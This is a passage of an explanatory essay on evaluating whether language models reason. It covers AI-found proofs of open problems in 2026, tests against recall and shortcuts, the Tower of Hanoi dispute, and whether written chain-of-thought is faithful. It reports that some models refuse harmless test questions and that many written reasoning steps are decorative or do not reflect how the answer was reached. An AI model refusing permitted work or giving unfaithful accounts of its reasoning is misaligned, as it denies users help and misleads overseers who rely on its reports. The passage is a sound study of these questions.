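When Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, he noted that a suitably scaled square grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart, for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

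Erdős's construction treats the points of the grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It gets many equal distances by using more and more prime numbers. The model's proof instead fixes the set of primes and uses increasingly complicated number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. The number of unit distances then grows fast enough to exceed the conjectured limit.

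OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no harness for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues add that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Gowers describes this as the first famous open problem solved with no human intervention after training, apart from setting the problem.

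The number of attempts is less clear. OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, although Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* attributes the result to "a straightforward query to a chatbot". OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to *Remarks*, warns that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, which is better evidence of reliability than the first success.

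One attempt could still involve a lot of work. OpenAI published 120 pages of summarised reasoning. Rybin guesses that the original was 20 times as long, and on that basis estimates that it contained at most 1 to 2 million tokens and cost no more than $100. Two human experts used Codex to produce the published version, which Quanta Magazine calls a "rewritten summary", so it can't establish how the model found the proof.

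The proof itself is better evidence. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one new number system and keep adding primes. Every such system gives the same bound as the grid, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity and made no progress. A model that only followed the most obvious analogy would probably have got stuck too.

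The model's version was also harder than necessary. It used many primes where one is enough, so it needed a more delicate argument to show that suitable number systems exist. Alon and colleagues shortened this part using results already in the literature. The extra difficulty is only weak evidence that the model did not copy a finished proof from a specialist, who would probably have avoided it.

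Most of the ingredients came from earlier work. Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas, and says we can't assume ignorance, as we might with a human author, because the model is in some sense familiar with all of the literature. This affects who deserves credit for the ideas, but it doesn't undermine the claim about how the result was produced, because combining known methods to prove something new is a derivation, and mathematicians do it all the time.

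Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky. He thinks an expert would have needed only a fairly short set of hints to find this proof, fewer than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 solution of a related Erdős problem. Wood believes that a suitable group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but would have had no reason to try. These judgements are about how difficult the discovery was, and somebody still has to derive a short proof that everyone had overlooked.

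#### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Liu reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and form 372 families of results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Disclosing the number of problems was a clear improvement on the announcement in May. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give an exact success rate, since families of results don't correspond exactly to problems, but the figures make clear that the model failed on most of what it tried.

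A major result in computer science came in the same month, when Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its n variables to true or false, where the formula is a list of conditions with three terms each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under the hypothesis the number of steps must grow exponentially with n whatever the method. They refuted it with a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is a function that grows more slowly than n.

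According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation, with a proof checked in Lean, on 26 October. Anthropic's statement rules out human steering for the central idea, but leaves open how many runs the model needed, which tools it used and how much people helped with the rest of the paper.

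The dates provide some of the missing evidence. Claude found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have learned it from there. When systems from two companies reach the same result separately, a lucky accident or an unreported hint is less likely to explain both. The dates help less with the unit distance problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, but this was days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, anyone setting the problem knew that the conjecture was false, and a prompt that asked for a counterexample would have given away Gowers's most valuable hint. One would have to see the prompt to judge how independent the result was.

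The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and it determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with Claude. Liu reports that it consists of a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines and a short explanatory note.

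"Working with Claude" could mean that Alpöge only set the problem, or that Alpöge supplied the main idea and Claude filled in the details. Lean checks whether each line follows from what came before, but it doesn't show who thought of it. The proof is therefore very strong evidence about what the mathematician and the model can do together. To decide how much of the credit belongs to Claude, we would need the record of their conversation, including the approaches Alpöge told it to drop.

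### What a machine-checked proof supports

A machine-checked proof most directly supports one of the five claims one might make about an answer, that it is correct. The checker compares the proof with a formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Liu notes that OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids in September 2026, and that critics then disputed whether the formal version captured the informal one.

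If the problem was really open, the proof is also strong evidence for the process claim, because there was no solution to recall and guessing could not produce thousands of valid steps. But the claim applies to whatever produced the proof, which may be a model, a model with a harness, or a model and a mathematician. The claim also leaves open how much insight was involved. In 1996, a program called EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a question open since the 1930s. EQP derived the result through steps that depended on the problem, but Liu classes its method as more or less brute-force search. Language models search far more selectively, since there are far too many possible long proofs for them to try one after another.

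A single proof is little evidence of reliability, which is why the 4,000 attempted problems are informative. A valid proof also does not show that the model's written reasoning is faithful.

Very little supports the claim that the model reasons as people do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model that solved the unit distance problem "is reasoning like a human would", and Arul Shankar, in *Remarks*, calls its proof very "human". But models learn mathematics largely from human proofs, so the mimicry argument applies here.

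Bubeck also thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their results because of how they got them. This is reasonable for a machine-checked proof, because the theorem is true however the model found the proof, and anyone can build on it. It is less convincing when nobody can check the answer, because confidence in it then has to come from trust in the process or from a long record of success on similar questions.

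In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to treating solved problems as the goal. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for what mathematicians really want, which is understanding. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, so one can agree with them and still count a new proof as strong evidence that a system reasons.

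Some of the recent proofs have so far produced much more understanding than others. Alon and colleagues reduced the unit distance proof to a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could follow, and Bloom says, with some qualification, that the proof has taught us something new about the problem. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, so mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true will have to start with the short note.

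## Tests that separate reasoning from recall and shortcuts

A model that proves a theorem no one had proved before cannot have recalled the proof, but most claims about reasoning rest on ordinary problems, which the model may have seen in some form. A tester can still learn a lot from these problems by changing them so that recall or a shortcut would give a different answer from working them out. The table applies five such tests to the letters problem.

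| Test | With the letters problem | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule | Write each pair with its later letter first | Reciting the familiar solution | A stored solution to the changed version |
| Change names or numbers | Ask about H instead of G | A stored answer | A stored method |
| Ask for the rule | Ask why the count has two cases | A right answer from an unintended pattern | An explanation made up afterwards |
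| Train a model from scratch | Train a small network on up to ten letters and test it on twelve | A hidden copy in the training data | Large models may work differently |
| Repeat and vary | Ask about every letter several times | A lucky success | A shortcut that always works |

### Changed rules

If each pair has its later letter first, the last word always begins with L. The chance that L's partner is G is 1 in 11, so the answer is 12. This version is much easier than the original, but a model that recites the familiar two-case argument will still answer 821.

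In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of eleven kinds of task. For addition, they switched from base 10 to base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. They also checked that the models understood the new rule, for example by asking which number comes next. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 but often wrong in base 9, even when it wrote out its steps.

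The drop suggests that GPT-4's success in base 10 depended partly on practice with base 10, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was only recalling stored answers. A model that had only stored ordinary sums would be right in base 9 only when the answers in the two bases are the same, as they are for 12 + 13. Across their tasks, the researchers found some general ability alongside procedures that worked only under familiar conditions. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a fair test would compare the model's drop with theirs.

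The closest evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models without tools on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some questions require a model to manipulate symbols by a stated rule, regardless of what the symbols normally mean. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on the mathematical and algorithmic questions, even when an answer counted as correct only if the model got the question right every time.

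Models still sometimes solve the well-known version of a puzzle and miss the detail that has changed, or accept a false premise. These errors made up about 8 per cent of the wrong answers and less than 1 per cent of all attempts, though many of the questions had no well-known version. A language model sorted the mistakes by cause, so these figures are approximate.

### Changed names and numbers

Asking about H instead of G rules out a stored answer of 821, but the model could still be applying a method it learned from semantic duplicates. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues ran this kind of test by turning 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Every model tested did worse when the numbers changed, although the drop was small for the best models of the time.

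Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. They seem to have used a shortcut of putting every number in the question into the calculation. But school problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so the models might instead have assumed that the questioner wanted the small kiwis left out. A tester could separate these explanations by stating in the problem that every kiwi counts.

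More recent models seem to depend less on how a problem is presented. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro still did well on block-stacking problems after the researchers disguised them. The length of its reasoning also grew in proportion to the number of steps a systematic search would need. Recall of a familiar puzzle would not easily explain either result.

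Kelly and colleagues wrote three variants of each of their questions by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering a picture. The twelve best models scored within 4.5 percentage points of their results on the originals. Because the originals were also new, the comparison provides little evidence about whether models remember published questions, but it does show that the testers' first wording gave the models no special advantage.

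### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A model can solve a puzzle by a rule that the puzzle's maker didn't intend. Suppose the smallest shape disappears in every example and is always blue. A model that removes the blue shape will get the next puzzle right if the smallest shape is blue again.

Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve puzzles about coloured grids and state the rule behind each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, where each group tests a simple concept, such as inside and outside. When the researchers gave the grids as text, some models were as accurate as people, but the models' rules matched the intended concept much less often than people's did. Quanta Magazine reports this as evidence that reasoning models can do very well on a carefully designed test by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

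With images, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by the answers alone would have overestimated the models on text and underestimated them on images.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used. If the intended rule is "remove the smallest shape" but the model works out "remove the blue shape" from the examples, it has still drawn a conclusion from evidence. Its unintended rule therefore counts more against the claim that it grasped the concept than against the claim that it reasoned. A better test is another puzzle in which the smallest shape is red, because the two rules give different answers and the tester doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation.

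### Models whose whole training is known

A researcher who trains a small network from scratch knows everything in its training data. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye and colleagues wrote a program that generates school maths problems and trained a network only on these. The network was about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the problems had far more possible solution patterns than it could store. The network solved new problems almost perfectly, including some that needed more steps than any in its training, and it usually left out calculations the question didn't require. This is strong evidence that training on text can produce more than recall.

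According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained a model on simple letter operations, such as shift ciphers and a rotation that turns APPLE into EAPPL. A model trained only on four-letter words failed on words of three or five letters, adding or dropping characters so that they fit the usual pattern. Inserting meaningless tokens before the letters also disrupted it. The researchers call this kind of reasoning a "brittle mirage".

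The model also failed when the researchers trained it on one operation and tested it on another, but a network may have no way to identify an operation that was absent from its training. The failure on five-letter words is better evidence because the operation was the same. Even so, training only on four-letter words gives a network little basis for treating length as unimportant, whereas Ye and colleagues' network had trained on problems of many lengths.

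Results like these also depend on the network. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), one small model solved 84 per cent of puzzles at sizes 8 and 9 and 75 per cent at size 10, all larger than those it had trained on. GPT-2 solved 21 to 25 per cent at the sizes used in training and none at larger ones. It mostly failed by getting stuck in loops at the training sizes and by making illegal moves at larger ones.

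The main objection to these experiments is that a tiny network trained on one task may not represent a model trained on trillions of tokens. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their argument with a Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then said it was a normal year. But when a reporter for The Decoder tried the question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered it correctly. Controlled experiments can show that a certain kind of training is enough to produce a method or a shortcut in some network, but finding out which one a commercial model uses requires testing that model.

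### What consistency shows

A shortcut may work on some versions of a question and fail on others, so testers also repeat and vary each question and count how often a model answers correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families, each with an original and three variants. One family is about counting objects and includes a question about how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

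They ran every question six times and calculated the chance that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, would all be right. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in each family to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right. One wrong answer among the six attempts at one question cuts a family's score to a third.

The five best models were right in 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but averaged only 86 per cent on this stricter measure. This might suggest that they lack some basic rules. But a model that has every rule and occasionally slips would also score lower when it has to be right every time. If each attempt independently has a 97 per cent chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is

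0.97⁵ = 0.86,

and the chance of sixteen in a row is

0.97¹⁶ = 0.61.

The real models did much better than 61 per cent, so their mistakes weren't spread evenly over all attempts. They tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time.

A model that lacked the rule behind a family of four questions should usually fail all four. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 93.8 per cent on individual questions when it had to answer each one correctly four times. Its score for whole families would also be 93.8 per cent if it always passed or failed all the questions in a family together, and 77.4 per cent (0.938⁴) if its results on the four questions were independent. Its actual score was 80.5 per cent, much closer to the second figure, which is what one would expect if the model were not missing rules. For each of the top 12 models, most of the families with any mistakes had them on only one of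 the four questions.

Different models often failed on the same question. In one family of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. Random slips would be spread across the four variants, and so would errors caused by a missing rule that all four require. Something about that variant must have been hard for the models, even though the researchers had checked that it was unambiguous.

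These scores also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The models had to be right sixteen times in a row, whereas the human raters answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly in one attempt each. A person with that accuracy, making errors independently, would be right all sixteen times only about 21 per cent of the time.

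### When a failure misleads

Misreading a picture caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, the mistake is very weak evidence about whether it can reason about them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe this problem using the distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may panic and perform badly despite being competent.

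Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily apply this distinction when a model succeeds but tend to forget it when a model fails. They call this mistake of overlooking auxiliary factors "auxiliary oversight" and describe three kinds.

**Extra demands of the task.** Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to grammar. The researcher could ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". But the model must then also make an explicit judgement about grammar and report it as a number. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences avoids this demand. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when tested this way.

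A model may fail because it has too little computation when it must answer at once, yet succeed when it can write more. This still matters for current models. On the mathematical and algorithmic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families was 97.5 per cent at its high reasoning setting and 55.1 per cent at its low one. On questions about pictures, the difference was only about 3 points. Someone who tested the model only at the low setting would seriously underestimate its ability in mathematics.

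Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and examined how they worked internally. Some had already developed a general method but still gave wrong answers to new sums because answers memorised earlier in training interfered. Their scores on new sums improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

A model can also fail a question by refusing to answer it, which has nothing to do with reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of its attempts at Kelly and colleagues' harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its score for whole families from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent.

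Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. One study found that people were better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

#### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

It is not always clear which demands are extra. If ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat people on problems like this. Lewis and Mitchell then repeated the test with the alphabet in a shuffled order, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

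Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which models then could not do reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the results. They point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they go.

Any failure could be blamed on auxiliary factors, so such explanations need to be tested. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the demand, for example by numbering the letters in the shuffled alphabet so that the model need not count them. If the model then succeeds, counting was the obstacle. Whether counting is independent of analogy is partly a matter of definition. Someone who thinks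 a general ability to see analogies includes following an unfamiliar order will still regard the original failure as a failure of analogy.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known argument from failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted an alternative to competition mathematics. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better, which suggested that the older problems were in the training data. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

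- In the **Tower of Hanoi**, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In **Checker Jumping**, n red and n blue pieces in a row change places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In **River Crossing**, n actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
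- In **Blocks World**, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles, and a program checked every move. They compared some of the models with versions that did not write out their reasoning. The versions without written reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Both scored close to zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

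Three other findings made the collapse look like a failure of reasoning. The models wrote less as they approached the collapse, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reliably make the 31 moves for five disks, failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have been trained on few of them. They concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

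#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the reply that became well known the fastest. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. The paper made three main objections.

The most damaging criticism was that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked every model wrong for failing to solve such cases. They later dropped these sizes from their analysis and replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

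Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of space, or stopping because they expected to. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment had calculated that only much shorter solutions would fit, because it assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the real limit, and put more weight on the models' choosing to stop. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models' mistakes came early. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, and a decision to stop early would not explain it.

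In a small, informal trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models could express the general method, but recall could explain their success, because such programs are a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they defend their ban on tools. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer, and learns nothing about a student who gets it from software.

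#### The reruns

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is strong evidence that output limits are not the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

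The result was very different when they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle on which the earlier models had collapsed.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, one pair can act as the crew and take the other pairs across one at a time, so everyone always travels with their own agent. The solution repeats this simple pattern 99 times, which supports Lawsen's argument that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.

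#### How small slips look like a collapse

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so even a model that knows the method perfectly but gets one move in 200 wrong would soon be likely to make a mistake as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
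| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model's ability is the same in every row, but a graph of its scores would show a collapse at around eight disks. This is a problem for *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, in which Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model is following an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on heuristics. They also give the formula behind the table, in which the chance of success is roughly p to the power of the number of moves. By that formula, a model that follows the algorithm with occasional slips will show an abrupt decline too.

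Real models don't slip at a constant rate. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a more realistic account. To make each move, a model has to attend to a few relevant tokens among thousands of similar ones. It gives a little attention to the wrong ones, and these small errors add up until a wrong token wins. Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task, c, and two numbers estimated from the data: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

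accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 steps, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400.

They tested this on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the disks had random labels, so a memorised list of moves would not help. The prompt also gave a simple rule for choosing each move, so the models had nothing to plan. Their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the formula.

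Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that giving models the algorithm did not help, perhaps because the models already had it and failed in carrying it out. The errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the network before it picks a token, so they would remain even without random sampling. Shojaee and colleagues' argument that sampling was not to blame, based on DeepSeek-R1 still collapsing when they removed the randomness, therefore does not rule out such errors.

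Raju and Netrapalli's account has gaps. Many processes could produce a smoothly falling curve, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many of them. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and fitted only when the prompt made the model follow one set procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula also doesn't obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. Both results may mean that the models use a method inconsistently, which is a more serious failing than making occasional mistakes while following it.

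*LEAD* (2026) describes a way to tell such failures apart. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model must write down its next move and the resulting position. A wrong move from a correctly recorded position is an error in choosing the move, while a wrong position recorded after a correct move is an error in tracking the position. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes one move, so errors cannot build up over a long text.

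#### What newer models do

Utsho and colleagues tested nine kinds of puzzle on models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50 per cent, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The pattern Apple found therefore also appears in newer models, though the April 2026 study included some that were already old, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

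OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong", that a quirk in the training of now obsolete models had caused them, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article gives no data for this. It is plausible, given how far models have advanced, and easy to check by giving a current model the disks with random labels and no tools, then increasing the number of moves until it fails. This would measure the limit on how long the model can follow a rule without help. Subbarao Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon", and says that newer models seem to have extended it, though unevenly.

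A limit of that kind rules out a claim of reliability on puzzles with 1,000 moves, but the claim about process can still hold. Someone who makes 200 correct moves with randomly labelled disks and then slips has followed the rule 200 times. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems that follow algorithms dependably, whether or not this counts as reasoning. For practical work, a program that checks each move and sends back the illegal ones may be enough.

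## Whether the written reasoning is evidence

A reasoning model given the letters problem writes a page of working before it answers 821. The page looks like a record of steps that depend on the problem, which is the evidence required for the process claim, and many researchers read it that way. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, the share was 38 per cent.

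Relying on a model's written reasoning requires knowing whether its steps are valid, whether they affected the answer, and whether they describe how the model reached it. Steps can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If a model recalls 821 and then writes a textbook justification, the steps are valid but had no effect on the answer. A model that miscounts the pairings and carries the mistake through reaches its answer by invalid steps. A model could also use every step it wrote but leave out the remark in the prompt that pointed it to 821.

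### Checking the steps

Nwadike and colleagues call written reasoning valid when each step is correct under the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They want mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recalculating the arithmetic, running the code or replaying the record of tool calls. Where no such check exists, they would have someone grade the steps against a rubric, and they treat the result as weaker evidence. In the letters problem, a program can confirm that 1,800 pairings put G first in the last word, but a sentence like "the other case works similarly" is harder to check.

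Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided the vagueness of English by using mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid, writing out a search before giving the path. The search followed A*, a standard algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next. It ranks each cell by

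f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal in rows and columns, ignoring walls. A cell three moves from the start, with the goal four columns and five rows away, scores 3 + 9 = 12. The algorithm prints a line whenever it adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, so a program can check the whole search.

Networks trained only on correct searches still often wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy but did not consistently make the searches more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. This is expected, because the reward did not depend on the search. An invalid search may still have been useful, since one wrong number in a long search can break the rules without changing the path, but a correct path was poor evidence that the search was valid.

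### Altering the steps

One way to test whether a step affected the answer is to change the step and see whether the answer changes, as with the 1,700 in the letters problem. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* to score every step in a model's working. They cut off the working just after the step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer. They then repeated this with small random changes to the numbers in the step.

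This comparison alone could miss a step that matters. If the model has written 1,800 in three places, changing one of them may not affect the answer. So the researchers also make the comparison after altering all the earlier steps, which shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without relying on those steps. The score is the average size of the two effects.

Suppose the step is "1,800 + 120 = 1,920". With the earlier steps intact, the model gives 821 a probability of 0.95 if this step is intact and 0.93 if it is altered. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. Altering the step therefore lowers the probability by 0.02 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, and the score is the average, 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by at most half a percentage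 point on average.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in a model's earlier working. The model's check gave the correct result, but its final answer was still wrong. A line such as "wait, let me verify this" may therefore have no effect on what follows.

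A low score can have two causes, though. The model may already be sure of the answer, so nothing it writes makes a difference, or it may not yet have done enough of the working to find the answer. Just after a model has worked out that there are 10,395 pairings, it might give the answer, 821, a probability of one in a thousand whether or not somebody alters that number. The step then scores almost zero, even if the model needs the number later as the denominator. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. A tester could tell the two cases apart by checking the probabilities as well as the difference between them.

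Deleting steps has a similar limitation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the rest back to the model, it kept most of its accuracy. But the model had written the remaining steps with the help of the deleted ones, and may have included their results. The experiment shows that the written reasoning contains a lot of repetition, but not that the model could have written the remaining steps without the deleted ones.

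In a further experiment, the researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pieces of its own working with the low-scoring half removed. On new MATH problems it then used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732, and was still right 88 per cent of the time. (The paper reports a 66 per cent reduction, but 488 is 67 per cent of 732, so the cut was about a third.) At least for this model, about a third of the text was unnecessary.

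### Swapped working

Valmeekam and colleagues went further, training some networks on examples that gave a maze, then the written search for a different maze, then the correct path through the first. These networks did about as well as those trained on the right searches, and better on kinds of maze that were absent from their training.

These networks had learned from examples in which the text was always irrelevant, so it is unsurprising that their answers didn't depend on it, and the result doesn't show that networks never use what they write. In the mazes, training on irrelevant text worked as well as training on relevant text. So the fact that models do better when they write out their reasoning is not enough to show that they use its content, although people often argue that it is.

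The text may help in some other way, such as by giving the network more room to compute. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

The length of the searches was also largely unrelated to how hard the maze was, so a long trace doesn't necessarily mean a hard problem. However, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on block-stacking puzzles did get longer with the number of steps required.

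#### The dispute over the name

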